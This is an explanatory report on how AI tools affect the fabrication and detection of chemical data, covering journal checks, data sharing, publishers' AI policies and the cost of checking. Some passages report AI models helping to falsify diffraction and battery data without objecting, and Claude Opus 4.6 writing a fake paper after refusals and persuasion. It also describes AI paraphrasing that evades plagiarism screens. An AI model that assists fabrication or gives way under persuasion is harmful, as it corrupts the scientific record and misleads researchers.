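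Rossner would go further than attaching files to papers by having institutions store raw data where nobody can alter or delete it. The file would then exist before anyone wrote the paper, and an investigator could see what else the instrument recorded that week. *Lost Data in Electron Microscopy* (2025) reports that a shared microscope facility had produced more than 150,000 images, of which only about 3,500 had appeared in journals. A genuine image normally has many related unpublished images, such as blurred shots and other parts of the same sample, while a generated one has none unless somebody fabricates them too.

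Graziani and colleagues suggest watermarking real data, as governments do banknotes, instead of trying to recognise every synthetic file. Neither a watermark nor a repository can show that the right substance was in the instrument. If the student measured a purchased compound and labelled the file "compound 12", the claim would be false even though the file was authentic. Somebody would have to measure the stored sample again or make a new one to find out.

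Repeating the experiment tests the chemical claim directly, whether or not the file is genuine. Matthew Faria, who worked on the survey with Besford, suggests publishing replication studies alongside high-impact papers, but they are hard to fund and very little replication happens now. Reeves-McLaren cites a finding that 89% of reported metal–organic frameworks had not been independently remade within 5 to 11 years of publication. A failed repeat doesn't prove fraud. Organic Syntheses, which repeats every procedure, turned down 7.5% of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because its checkers could not reproduce them. Ordinary causes, such as an unnoticed impurity, could explain many of those failures.

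Besford also wants referees to stop asking for perfect images. A few stray particles don't invalidate a conclusion about the rest, and pressure to remove them gives authors a reason to use AI.

### Demonstrations and confirmed cases

Nearly all the evidence that AI can fabricate chemical data comes from people who did it openly to warn others, as Davydiuk and Besford did with images. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen found that a general AI tool would help alter diffraction and battery data without objecting. Nature Nanotechnology's editors wrote in *Nanomaterials research in the age of AI-generated images* (2025) that using such images in a paper would be fabrication, and that peer review was never designed to catch fraud.

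As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which a chemist used generative AI to fabricate a published spectrum, diffraction pattern or microscope image. In late 2025, Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen found no such case among the almost 60,000 records in the Retraction Watch database of withdrawn papers. Established fraud in the field is of older kinds, such as Sezen's fabricated spectra.

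People have suspected AI-generated images in neighbouring fields. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates research fraud, said in Chemistry World's *AI-generated images could make it almost impossible to detect fake papers* (2022) that AI might have made the images in more than 600 fabricated studies, probably from one paper mill. Nobody has confirmed this. In November 2026, readers questioned a paper in the Journal of Translational Medicine in which a ruler had 12 divisions to the centimetre instead of 10. Hunan's provincial science department told the hospital concerned to investigate, according to 政事儿's *一张图撕掉论文造假遮羞布* (2026), but no finding had been published as of November 18.

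The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that fabrication is rare. Readers noticed the ruler because it was wrong, and they would probably have overlooked an image without such a mistake. Even when investigators prove that an image is false, they may not be able to tell whether AI made it unless the author confesses or they find the author's exchanges with the program.

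## What do chemistry journals check before publication?

Chemistry journals check crystal structures with a program and require authors to submit the measurements behind them. For almost everything else, they rely on people reading a PDF. Software may also scan a manuscript's wording, references and images for signs of copying or fabrication, but it doesn't test the chemistry.

Chemistry journals trust authors to report their data honestly. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Author responsibilities*, editors, referees and readers "have the right to assume" that a manuscript contains no fictitious or manipulated data.

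### Wording and references

If the student submits the paper on compound 12 to a journal, the journal office usually runs the text through a program before a referee sees it, to find passages that match published articles. Experimental sections nearly always contain matches, because chemists describe routine steps such as washing and drying in almost the same words. A high similarity score proves little by itself, so an editor has to look at which passages match.

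These programs compare wording, so someone can get around them by copying a paper in different words. Older paraphrasing software did this by swapping in synonyms, which produced strange expressions known as tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, had retracted nearly 100 conference papers because of them. All of the papers had passed the checks before publication, including one that discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably meaning smart grids and smart homes.

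Language models paraphrase fluently, so they are much less likely to leave such a trail. A Nature news item reposted on Slashdot describes a September 2025 preprint on this problem in biomedicine. The researchers identified more than 400 copycat papers in 112 journals and showed that AI-written versions could evade publishers' plagiarism checks. They suspect that paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, may be using this method, but had not shown this. A contributor to Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* had found it fairly easy to spot manuscripts that duplicated a single paper, but expected far more trouble with those assembled from fragments of many.

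References are easier to check because an invented paper can't be found. The journalist Benjamin Skuse tested this for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2026, with the agreement of the journal IEEE Access. He used AI to produce two manuscripts on optical solitons, light waves that keep their shape as they travel, and the journal's pre-check found problems with the citations (林, 2026, *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*).

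Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to produce the first manuscript, which described research that nobody had done. Jenny Mahoney, an editor at IEEE Access, ran it through two screening tools. The STM Integrity Hub, a service that publishers share, flagged 12 references as fabricated, and a tool from Molecular Connections could not verify 24. Gaetano Assanto, a specialist in solitons, thought the manuscript looked professional but doubted some of its physics claims.

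For the second manuscript, Skuse used FARS, an AI system that plans a study, runs the computations and writes the paper. Mahoney found no fabricated references in it, but she would still have rejected it because it cited so many preprints. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, none of which the screening tools had flagged.

Both manuscripts failed, but Mahoney knew they were a test, and an editor handling an ordinary submission may look less closely. Neither manuscript reached referees, so the test provides no evidence about peer review. It suggests that reference checking catches careless use of a chatbot better than it catches a system that cites real papers. A reference checker would find nothing wrong with a paper about a compound nobody had made if all the work it cited was real.

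Image screening has a similar gap. Programs such as Proofig missed nearly all the generated microscope images in the Nature Nanotechnology article. An ordinary organic chemistry paper may contain no microscope images. Its images are mostly spectra, and there is little evidence that any detector works on those.

### Why crystal structures get more scrutiny

Crystallographers store a structure in a crystallographic information file (CIF), a text file that lists the size of the unit cell, the position of each atom and the details of the measurement. The layout is standard, so a program can read any CIF.

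In early 2023, 12 leading organic chemistry journals, from publishers including the American Chemical Society (ACS), the Royal Society of Chemistry, Wiley and Elsevier, expected authors to run a checking program on their crystallographic information files (CIFs). The best known is checkCIF, from the International Union of Crystallography. It recalculates quantities that depend on one another, looks for physically unlikely features, and returns a list of graded alerts. Authors must fix or explain the most serious ones.

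The density is a simple example. Suppose compound 12 formed a good crystal after all, with four molecules in a unit cell of 1,640 cubic ångströms. Its density follows from the mass of one molecule (M), the number of molecules in the cell (Z), the cell's volume (V) and Avogadro's number (N):

density = Z × M / (N × V) = (4 × 317.4) / (0.6022 × 1,640) ≈ 1.29 grams per cubic centimetre

The factor 0.6022 combines Avogadro's number with the conversion from cubic ångströms to cubic centimetres. If the file gives a different density, the formula, the cell or the number of molecules is wrong.

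A forger could easily correct the density, but other quantities are harder to adjust. Suppose somebody takes this genuine file, relabels the fluorine atom as chlorine and claims a new compound. A bond from a benzene ring to fluorine is about 1.36 ångströms long, and one to chlorine is about 1.74, so the "chlorine" would sit much too close to the ring. Chlorine also has 17 electrons, while fluorine has nine. When the forger fits the relabelled structure to the original measurements, the fitting program has to spread the extra electrons out. This makes the atom appear to vibrate far more than its neighbours, which checkCIF can flag.

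The journals also required authors to deposit each CIF at the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, along with its structure factors, a table of the measured strengths of the X-ray reflections. This table is only a few processing steps from the original images, so another crystallographer can use it to fit the structure again from the beginning, which isn't possible with a picture of an NMR spectrum.

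Compulsory checks have not kept fraud out of crystallography. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen cite reports that around 800 papers in crystallography and exotic-chemistry journals came from paper mills. A consistency check can't establish whether anyone measured the crystal a file describes. Later investigators can at least examine the deposited files, which is seldom possible with other chemical data.

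### What authors share when sharing is optional

For data other than crystal structures, 11 of the same 12 journals recommended that authors put their primary data in a repository. Authors had to supply only processed data, usually as a PDF.

In a random sample of 20 research papers from each journal, all from February and March 2023, 239 of the 240 papers reported data, but only 47 shared any of it in primary form. In 39 of those 47, the primary data consisted of calculated atomic coordinates, most of them printed in a PDF.

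| Type of data | Papers that reported it | Papers that shared primary files |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 239 | 47 |
| NMR | 223 | 3 |
| Mass spectrometry | about 208 | 0 |

None of the 223 papers supplied the spectrometer's own file of the raw NMR signal (FID), so the true share in these journals was probably below 2%. Only three papers shared NMR data, in formats from which extra software can recover the FID.

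Strongly worded data policies did not help unless they were requirements. Wiley's European Journal of Organic Chemistry "expects" authors to archive the data behind their results in a public repository, but none of its 20 sampled papers had done so. Two of the journals required a standard file of coordinates for calculated structures, and every such file in the sample came from one of those two.

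Even the modest amount of repository use is partly automatic, because the ACS copies supporting information to the public repository Figshare, where the same PDF gets its own permanent identifier. Researchers had deposited data in a public repository themselves for only four of the 240 papers, and none of them chose a specialist repository that chemists can search by structure.

No paper gave any of its compounds a machine-readable identifier such as a SMILES string. To compare a peak list with a structure, a program must first work out the structure from a systematic name or a drawing, which rule-based software can't always do.

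These papers are more than three years old, and some guidance has changed since. In April 2024, the Royal Society of Chemistry began recommending that FIDs be deposited in general or institutional repositories. This is still only a recommendation, and almost nobody followed recommendations of this kind in 2023.

### What referees can recalculate

Referees therefore receive mostly typed numbers and pictures. Readers rarely learn which of these a referee checked, although journals have begun to publish referees' reports. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Processes and policies*, more of its journals are offering this, but not yet all.

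Some reported numbers can be checked without raw data. Accurate mass is the easiest, because anyone can recalculate the expected value from just the formula and the ion. *What I Learned from Analyzing Accurate Mass Data of 3000 Supporting Information* (Christmann, 2024) describes the script used to find that only about 40% of supporting information files from Organic Letters were free of mass errors.

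The script finds each accurate mass in a PDF and extracts the formula, the type of ion, the calculated mass and the measured mass. It then recalculates the expected mass and compares all three numbers. If the formula doesn't fit, the script tries small changes, such as adding a hydrogen atom, and suggests the version that does. It takes less than a second per file on a laptop. Christmann, who had never used Python, followed a four-hour tutorial and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write much of the code.

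Eugenol, the main component of clove oil, can illustrate what Christmann's script looks for. Its formula is C10H12O2. In a mass spectrometer it often picks up a sodium atom that has lost an electron, forming an ion written as [M+Na]+. The exact mass of eugenol is 164.0837, sodium adds 22.9898, and the missing electron takes away 0.0005, so the ion should have a mass of 187.0730. The next table shows what happens when an author gets this sum wrong, and how often the script found each kind of mistake.

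| Mistake | Result for eugenol with sodium | Error in parts per million | Cases in Organic Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.0730 | 0 | |
| Forgetting the lost electron | 187.0735 | 3 | 20,256 |
| Using a whole number for the added atom (23 for sodium) | 187.0837 | 58 | 238 |
| Using average atomic weights | 187.19 | about 650 | 42 |

The atomic weights on a periodic table are wrong for this purpose because they average the masses of each element's isotopes, such as carbon-12 and carbon-13. A mass spectrometer separates the isotopes, so chemists have to use the mass of a single isotope.

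Forgetting the electron's mass is the most common mistake and the least harmful. But the error of three parts per million is more than half of the five that Longbottom and Morgan allow, so a good measurement may appear to fail or a poor one to pass.

### How bad the results were

Christmann screened 3,028 files from 2023 and most of 2024 and found readable masses in 2,912 of them. Of the roughly 102,000 masses, 29% had an error, or 9% excluding errors from ignoring the electron's mass.

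The 40% figure also leaves them out. It is the share of files with no other mass errors, so the share that followed the ACS's style guide exactly must have been lower. *What I Learned from Analyzing Accurate Mass Data of 3000 SI Files* (2024), a slightly earlier version of the paper on the chemistry preprint server ChemRxiv, gave the share of consistent and compliant files as one third.

Far fewer than 60% of the files contained doubtful chemistry. Many of the remaining errors were matters of convention. In about 4,000 of some 9,400 cases, the calculated mass was correct but the printed formula left out the added hydrogen or sodium. The 280 errors in the last two rows of the table are the serious ones, and Christmann traces many of them to a basic misunderstanding of how to calculate an exact mass. Even if each were in a different file, they would affect fewer than one file in ten.

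The errors were also clustered. An average file held 35 masses, so if the 9% of masses with errors had been scattered at random, only about 3% of the files would have had no errors, not 40%. Authors evidently make the same mistake throughout a paper, so a referee who recalculates two or three masses has a good chance of finding a problem that affects all of them.

In an earlier check, in 2004, Jonathan Goodman's group at Cambridge tested a program for checking experimental data on 10 papers in detail and on 100 paragraphs of data from 50 papers. The group concluded that published data were highly accurate, but samples of that size can easily miss a serious mistake that affects about three in every thousand masses.

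The ACS's own guide shows how loose the conventions can be. Its model entry for an accurate mass gives a calculated value of 258.1101 and a found value of 258.1074, a difference of 10.5 parts per million. That is more than Christmann's script tolerates and twice Longbottom and Morgan's limit.

Christmann's script tests only whether the numbers agree with one another. It can't detect a mismatch between the formula and the structure, and the invented reading for compound 12 would pass.

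### When a measurement agrees with a mistake

The most worrying cases were those where the reported measurement agreed with a miscalculated value, as with compound 12 earlier. Suppose an author uses 23 as the mass of sodium and reports a measured mass of 187.0835 for eugenol. That is within about one part per million of the miscalculated mass, 187.0837, but about 56 parts per million above the correct one.

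A badly calibrated instrument could be wrong by that much, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for its error to match the author's. The other compounds in the paper can usually show whether calibration is to blame. A calibration fault tends to shift every mass by a similar proportion, so an error of 0.011 at mass 187 would grow to about 0.029 at mass 500, whereas using 23 for sodium shifts every mass by 0.011. If all the found values in a paper are 0.011 too high whatever the mass, calibration is a poor explanation.

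A "found" value that matches a wrongly calculated mass may not have been invented. A laboratory that measures samples for others might report only the formula and the deviation, say one part per million. A student who then worked backwards from a wrongly calculated mass would get a "found" value that no instrument had shown. That is bad practice, but the sample and the measurement would have been real. In rare cases, wrongly using the average weight instead of the exact mass gives almost the same result. For one ion containing boron, the exact mass is 265.1871 and the average weight is 265.1870, because boron's lighter isotope offsets carbon's heavier one.

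The instrument's file would distinguish these possibilities, but none of the sampled papers that reported mass spectra came with one. An editor who notices the pattern can only ask the authors for the file.

### Error rates that have nothing to do with AI

Christmann doesn't attribute these mistakes to AI. Many break a convention, and others come from retyping numbers or from chemists having learned the wrong method. Other kinds of measurement have similar problems, and any estimate of the damage AI does to the literature must use these errors as a baseline.

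X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy is a standard way to identify the elements at a solid's surface and how they are bonded. X-rays knock electrons out of the surface, and the electrons' energies depend on the atoms they came from. Peaks in the resulting spectrum often overlap, so an analyst has to decide how many there are and fit a curve to each. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen cite a review of more than 1,300 papers that used the technique. More than 40% contained errors that could have significantly affected their conclusions. Of the papers reviewed, 35% gave no details of the spectrometer and 85% did not name the analysis software, so a reader would struggle to repeat the fit.

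The same authors estimate that 20–30% of analyses contain basic inaccuracies across common techniques for characterising materials. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Christmann's, because one reviewer counted errors that might change a conclusion and Christmann counted every departure from a convention. But because errors are this common, finding one in a manuscript is weak evidence that AI wrote it.

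Powder diffraction has mistakes that a referee can spot from the printed numbers. In a Rietveld refinement, the noise in the measurement sets a floor on how well even a correct structure can fit. Crystallographers call this floor Rexp, and compare the actual misfit, Rwp, with it:

χ² = (Rwp / Rexp)²

A χ² of one means that the fit is as good as the noise allows. If Rexp is 8% and Rwp is 6%, χ² is 0.56, which is better than the noise allows. Either the authors have overestimated the noise, or their model has so many adjustable quantities that it is fitting the noise as well as the peaks. Published papers contain such values, as Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen point out. They also contain negative values for how much an atom vibrates, which are physically impossible. A program could flag both, as checkCIF flags a wrong density, if authors supplied the numbers in a standard file.

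### Publishers' rules on AI

Publishers have written rules about AI faster than they have changed their checks. The rules agree on the main points: an AI program can't be an author, people must disclose using one, and those people are responsible for everything in the paper.

The Royal Society of Chemistry requires authors to describe any use of AI tools in producing the manuscript, in either the experimental section or the acknowledgements. It doesn't allow AI tools to be listed as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work, consent to publication or hold legal obligations. The human authors are fully accountable for any false statement an AI tool writes.

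The American Chemical Society (ACS) requires authors to disclose AI use in the acknowledgements and explain when and how they used the tools, according to *American Chemical Society AI Guidelines*, a summary by Enago, a company that sells services to authors. In March 2026, Enago found no explicit ACS guidance on using AI to refine or format data, beyond the general duty to disclose. This gap is a problem because using AI to clean up a spectrum can do more harm than using it to edit text.

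The omission may since have been corrected. The ACS has overhauled its ethical guidelines, which now cover data integrity, image preparation, citations and the disclosure of AI use. *ACS Catalysis AI policy*, from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, dates the latest update of the society's AI policy to November 6, 2026. The company's *ACS Nano AI policy* adds that authors must describe the use of AI in a graphic in its caption, and that the summary picture in the table of contents should not include AI-generated images.

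Elsevier's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* require authors to submit a separate declaration with their manuscript, in which they name the AI tool, explain its purpose, and confirm that people reviewed and edited the result. The Nature Portfolio journals, which belong to Springer Nature, exclude language models from authorship because nobody can hold a program accountable.

Journals' rules on penalties are vaguer than their rules on authors' duties. Manusights reports that editors at ACS Nano can treat substantial undisclosed AI use as a breach of publication ethics, and that their response depends on when the use is discovered and whether it affects the scientific record. The Royal Society of Chemistry follows the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for publishers. The society may correct or retract a paper, but it penalises authors only in "the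 most extreme and unusual cases". The editorial board and the chair of the society's Publishing Board must agree to any such penalty, which lasts for a limited time.

Preprint servers' rules have the most influence on what reaches readers unchecked. ChemRxiv puts a notice on each preprint stating that it had not been peer reviewed when posted. The computer science section of arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, no longer accepts review articles that have not passed peer review elsewhere. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, attributes this rule to the volume of poor AI-written submissions. The researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a convincing paper on absurd research, and the model complied after a few refusals and some persuasion.

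Rules that require authors to disclose AI use depend on the authors' honesty. FARS had put a statement in Skuse's second manuscript that an automated system had done the research. Skuse deleted it and added his own name before submitting, and the screening tools did not reveal the change. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* points out that journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI use that authors don't declare.

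Disclosure also has little to do with whether the chemistry is right. If the student used a chatbot to polish the English in the paper on compound 12 and forgot to mention it, the student would break the rule, but the data would be sound. A paper that disclosed the chatbot but let it write the peak list might comply with the rule and still contain a spectrum that nobody had measured. An editor could detect this by asking for the raw NMR data (the FID).

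## What does checking cost, and who pays?

Checking a chemical claim can take a computer less than a second or a chemist days at the bench, depending on how thorough the check is. Journals can afford to run the quick computer checks on every manuscript, but they hardly ever pay for bench work, which leaves much of the checking to whoever later tries to use the result.

### Checks in order of cost

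| Check | Time or price |
|---|---|
| Recalculate a formula or mass | Under a second per file with Christmann's script |
| Look up a compound in a database | Free in PubChem |
| Open a cited paper and find the claim | Rarely timed |
| Re-read a spectrum | About 40 minutes per compound for the chemists who competed with SECS |
| Re-analyse raw data | Rarely timed for people; 23 minutes for Claude Opus 5 on one routine proton NMR file |
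| Repeat a synthesis | About a day for one simple reaction, plus chemicals |

An ordinary check probably takes less than 40 minutes, because those chemists had to work out unknown structures and a referee only has to judge a proposed one. Solids can take much longer. The A-Lab team re-fitted its diffraction patterns by hand, and the correction appeared more than two years after the paper, though much of that time presumably went on other things.

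Language models can now also check a whole paper for mistakes. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the Black Spatula Project, which tests AI models on papers known to contain errors, spent between 15 cents and several dollars on each paper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a similar cost for auditing the tasks that researchers use to test AI systems. Five models checked 50 complex tasks for less than $15, or about 30 cents a task, but that doesn't include the time of the expert who had to review the findings.

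The time spent checking soon costs more than the computing. Tracing the 92% yield of compound 12 back to its source took seven steps, and the decisive detail was in a footnote. Repeating the reaction would have taken longer. Master Organic Chemistry's *Fun and Miscellaneous* (2015) describes a chemist named Docherty repeating a published reaction. Docherty added sodium hydride to an alcohol at 10:40 a.m. An analysis at 1:20 p.m. showed a mixture of starting material and product, and an NMR spectrum the next day showed a yield of 15%, compared with the reported 85%. One failed attempt can't show why the yields differ, so a fair test needs at least a second run.

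### A journal that repeats every procedure

Organic Syntheses runs such a test on everything it publishes. Danheiser (2025), in *Instructions for Authors*, sets out the process:

1. The authors run each reaction at least twice on exactly the scale they describe, which should normally give 2 to 50 grams of product. In general, no single reactant may cost more than $500 per run.
2. They write the procedure in unusual detail, down to what is attached to each neck of the flask, and show that the product is at least 97% pure.
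3. A member of the editorial board has the procedure repeated in their own laboratory. Each step must succeed at least twice, once on the authors' exact scale and otherwise on no less than half of it.
4. The checkers' yield may fall no more than about 5% below the authors'.
5. If something goes wrong, the editor asks the authors for advice. The published article includes any changes to the procedure and gives the checkers' yields instead of the authors'.

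Compound 12 would not reach an editor's laboratory. The student made 270 milligrams, so the reaction would need to be more than seven times larger, and the 5% of salt would put the product below the purity limit. The journal requires purity to be tested on the same material used to calculate the yield. The methods it accepts measure how much of a weighed sample is the compound, so they should reveal the salt.

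Some procedures fail despite this preparation, and published failure rates vary. Between 2010 and 2016, 7.5% of submissions failed. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) quotes an editorial in which Danheiser gave a rate of about 12% for 1982–2005 and 3–5% for more recent submissions. The 3–5% is a share of procedures and the 7.5% is a share of articles, which may explain part of the difference.

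Ordinary papers probably fail more often than those submitted to Organic Syntheses, where one article in 13 failed checking. Bergman and Danheiser (2016), in *Reproducibility in Chemical Research*, point out that authors who submit to the journal know somebody will repeat their work, write it up with exceptional care and help when the checkers get stuck. Bergman and Danheiser add that a complete failure to repeat published chemistry is rare, and that the usual problem is a lower yield or a less selective reaction.

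This process is hard to scale up because every submission takes time in an editor's laboratory. The journal has published its checked procedures in annual collections since 1921, according to the ACS Division of Organic Chemistry's *Organic Syntheses*. There seems to be no published figure for how many procedures it can check in a year. By comparison, Christmann's script needs less than an hour of computing to process about 3,000 supporting information files.

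### Editors' workload

Checking references takes far less work than repeating reactions, but it already takes up a lot of some editors' time. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Johnston uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks the suspicious ones by hand. She did none of this before 2025.

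Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, has a tool that flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, and some of those turn out to be harmless. GPTZero, which makes detection software, screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to a large AI conference and passed 9,000 of them, about 1%, to human checkers. If each of those took five minutes to check, which is only a guess, the work would still take 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks.

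*Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report from the publishers' association STM, draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations. Some large publishers now have integrity teams of more than 100 people. The experts' tools produce false positives, and the report warns that too many false positives create "unsustainable workloads". A clear case of plagiarism may take weeks to resolve, while a disputed case can take months or years. Times Higher Education's *'Unseen' efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* reports that the STM Integrity Hub finds about 1,000 suspect papers a month, out of 125,000 screened. None of these figures comes from a chemistry journal, but chemistry publishers face the same kind of work.

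Much of the time spent on checking goes into working out what a software flag means. Eggleton (2026), who heads research integrity at IOP Publishing, describes the problem in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it*. A bad reference may come from a misspelled name, a broken link or a chatbot, and the software can't show whether the author meant to deceive. She writes that every author the publisher questions claims to have been careless.

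### How false alarms add up

The workload depends heavily on how often a tool flags genuine papers. In an example with invented numbers, a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 20 of which contain fabricated data. It uses a tool that catches 70% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The tool flags 14 of the 20 guilty manuscripts and misses 6. It also flags about 10 of the 980 honest ones. An editor who rejected all 24 flagged manuscripts would be wrong about 10 of them. The share of flags that are right is

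share right = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of manuscripts that are fabricated, r is the detection recall and f is the false-positive rate. Changing only the false-positive rate gives these results:

| False-positive rate | Honest manuscripts flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 24 | 58% |
| 5% | 49 | 63 | 22% |
| 17% | about 167 | 181 | 8% |

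At 5%, more than three quarters of the accusations would be false, though the tool would catch as many fabricated papers as before. The 17% comes from work by Chelate and Heuer, cited in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), in which AI reviewers found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. The same paper cites Son and colleagues, who tested models in 2025 on manuscripts with errors serious enough to need a published correction. No model had a precision above 6.1%, so each raised at least 15 false alarms for every real error it found. Neither test involved chemistry, and newer models may do better.

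Flags are also less reliable when fabrication is rare. If only 2 of the 1,000 manuscripts were fabricated, only about 12% of the flags would be right, even with a false-positive rate of 1%.

An assumption of 20 in 1,000 is plausible, though the real figures measure other kinds of misconduct. Bergman and Danheiser report that the staff of Organic Letters found signs of manually removed NMR peaks in 2–3% of submissions. Removing a peak can hide an impurity, but it is less serious than inventing a spectrum. Adam Day of the analytics company Clear Skies told Chemistry World that around one paper in 50 has patterns that suggest a paper mill.

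Editors should also ask what a quoted false-alarm rate is a percentage of. The Black Spatula Project's rate is about 10%, according to heise online. If that means 10% of sound papers are flagged, the tool would wrongly flag 98 of the 980 honest manuscripts. If it means 10% of flagged papers are sound, a tool that caught 14 fabricated papers would wrongly flag only one or two.

A second check of a different kind can clear many honest authors. Suppose the editor asks all 24 authors for their raw data files, and that 90% of the honest authors and 20% of the guilty ones can supply convincing files (these percentages are also invented). About 12 manuscripts remain under suspicion, of which 11 are fabricated. However, the two checks together catch only 11 of the 20 fabricated papers, fewer than the first check alone. If the first check had a false-positive rate of 5%, the editor would have to write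 to 63 authors to catch the same 11.

### Does AI ease the burden or add to it?

Some observers think AI is reducing the effort of making claims much faster than the effort of checking them. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) compares the flood of AI-written papers to an attack that overwhelms a web server, which works whenever using up the victim's resources takes the attacker less effort than supplying them takes the victim. The post cites Raphael Wimmer of the University of Regensburg, who used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had not performed in 54 seconds.

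Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that honest research faces a related problem. AI agents now produce hypotheses in large numbers, but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory, and in most disciplines the gap between hypotheses proposed and hypotheses tested is "widening, not closing". Automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make a slow reaction finish sooner. Google DeepMind builds both the agents and an automated laboratory, so it has an interest in the public investment it recommends, though this doesn't weaken the point about slow reactions.

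The opposing view is that checking also takes little work with AI, and Lu (2026), in *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, gives a good example. One model searched 26,184 papers for the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. Automatic checks then rejected any value that did not appear word for word in the paper, or that came from a sentence that did not name the material. These checks were meant to stop errors such as listing iron selenide at 109 K, a value for a single layer of the compound on another crystal. The ordinary solid becomes superconducting near 8 K.

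To test the 3,137 surviving records, Lu had two other models read the full papers behind 500 of them. The first confirmed both the value and the material in 93.4% of cases, and the second in 91.8%. Lu checked by hand the 33 records that the first model did not accept, which took a small fraction of the reading that a full human audit would need. But this check can't catch errors in the records that the first model accepted. Both models came from the same developer, DeepSeek, so they may miss the same errors, and Lu warns that their agreement does not guarantee that the records are correct.

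Sampling can make such audits cheaper, but the results are less precise. *ORCHID* (2026) describes an audit in which AI helped compare a sample of 110 published thermodynamic values with their source pages. Three were recorded wrongly, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

The optimistic view fits checks that need only text and files, such as recalculating a mass, looking up a formula, finding a cited paper or spotting duplicated data. Polat and colleagues cut formula look-ups by two thirds by having their verifier consult the database only after a flag. The pessimistic view fits repeating a synthesis or measuring a stored sample again. Only those checks can settle whether the student made a new substance like compound 12, and AI can write the procedure and the peak list in seconds.

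Interpreting spectra falls between these cases. AI can read them faster than a chemist, but forgers can use AI too. Schneider (2026), in *How AI will end science fraud*, expects trained AI tools to produce flawless chemical data, including raw files, while other AI tools find tiny duplications inside spectra that look genuine. A forger can also run any public checking program before submitting and fix whatever it flags. Honest authors can improve their papers the same way, by correcting mistakes such as a wrong mass.

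### Authors, referees, curators and readers

Authors currently bear the smallest share of the work of checking. Bergman and Danheiser want more research groups to have a colleague from outside the project repeat a representative reaction using only the supporting information. This takes a few days and tests whether the instructions are complete. DSHR's Blog borrows the principle from computer security that whoever requests a service should have to spend more effort than whoever provides it. Requiring authors to submit raw files works this way, because an honest chemist usually has them already and a forger has to make them. Authors whom a tool wrongly flags also face delays and have to prove their innocence.

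Referees usually give their time without pay. Bergman and Danheiser think more careful reading might have stopped several papers with fabricated results, and they want journals to ask referees explicitly whether the experimental detail is adequate. Google DeepMind suggests letting referees use AI agents for objective tasks such as finding errors. Many organisations currently forbid this.

Curators have to deal with the mistakes that enter their databases. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used a language model to collect measurements of how strongly a voltage changes the way various crystals bend light. Extraction cost less than ten US cents per paper. The program accepted 414 of 816 values, rejected 187 and held 215 for review. Of the 112 accepted values that the researchers could check against a trusted reference, 30 were defective. Simple rules,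 mainly about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30 without any reference. Measuring the system's accuracy also required 303 values that people had read by hand from 16 papers, and the extraction cost doesn't include that work.

Manoj and colleagues run the cheapest checks first. Programs test the format and source of each value, then the physics, then agreement between papers. A model looks for values that don't fit the rest, and people review what is left, starting with the most suspicious.

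Later readers lose time to errors that others miss. In a test by Manoj and colleagues on data with known errors, 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong before cleaning. Someone searching for the best material looks at the largest values first, and might spend weeks trying to make a material whose listed value is wrong. Readers of individual papers lose time too. The chemist Peter Scott of the University of Warwick told Scientific American that synthetic chemists spend most of their time "getting literature reactions to work".

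Repeating a procedure before publication saves time overall only if enough groups will use it. Suppose that two test runs take six working days in total, and that a group that tries a faulty procedure loses three days (invented figures). If 7.5% of procedures are faulty, each group loses 0.075 × 3 = 0.225 days on average, so the tests save time only if at least 27 groups try the procedure. If 20% are faulty, the tests break even at ten groups. Organic Syntheses concentrates on useful compounds and widely applicable methods, which many groups are likely to try. Most new compounds, including compound 12, will probably never attract that many.

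## What happens to false results once they are published?

False results often stay in circulation for years. Chemists keep citing them, and databases keep providing them until a journal acts. AI systems also repeat claims from retracted papers, though most tests of this have been in medicine. Errors in chemistry could plausibly build up as models train on AI output, but nobody has shown this happening so far.

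Suppose a student publishes a paper that shows a compound with its methoxy group in the wrong position, and no referee notices. A review article repeats the wrong structure, and a curator adds it to PubChem. A developer includes both in the training text of a language model, and another chemist gets the wrong structure from the model. Even if the student later corrects the paper, the error will remain in the review, the database and the model until somebody updates each of them.

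### Crystal structures from a paper mill

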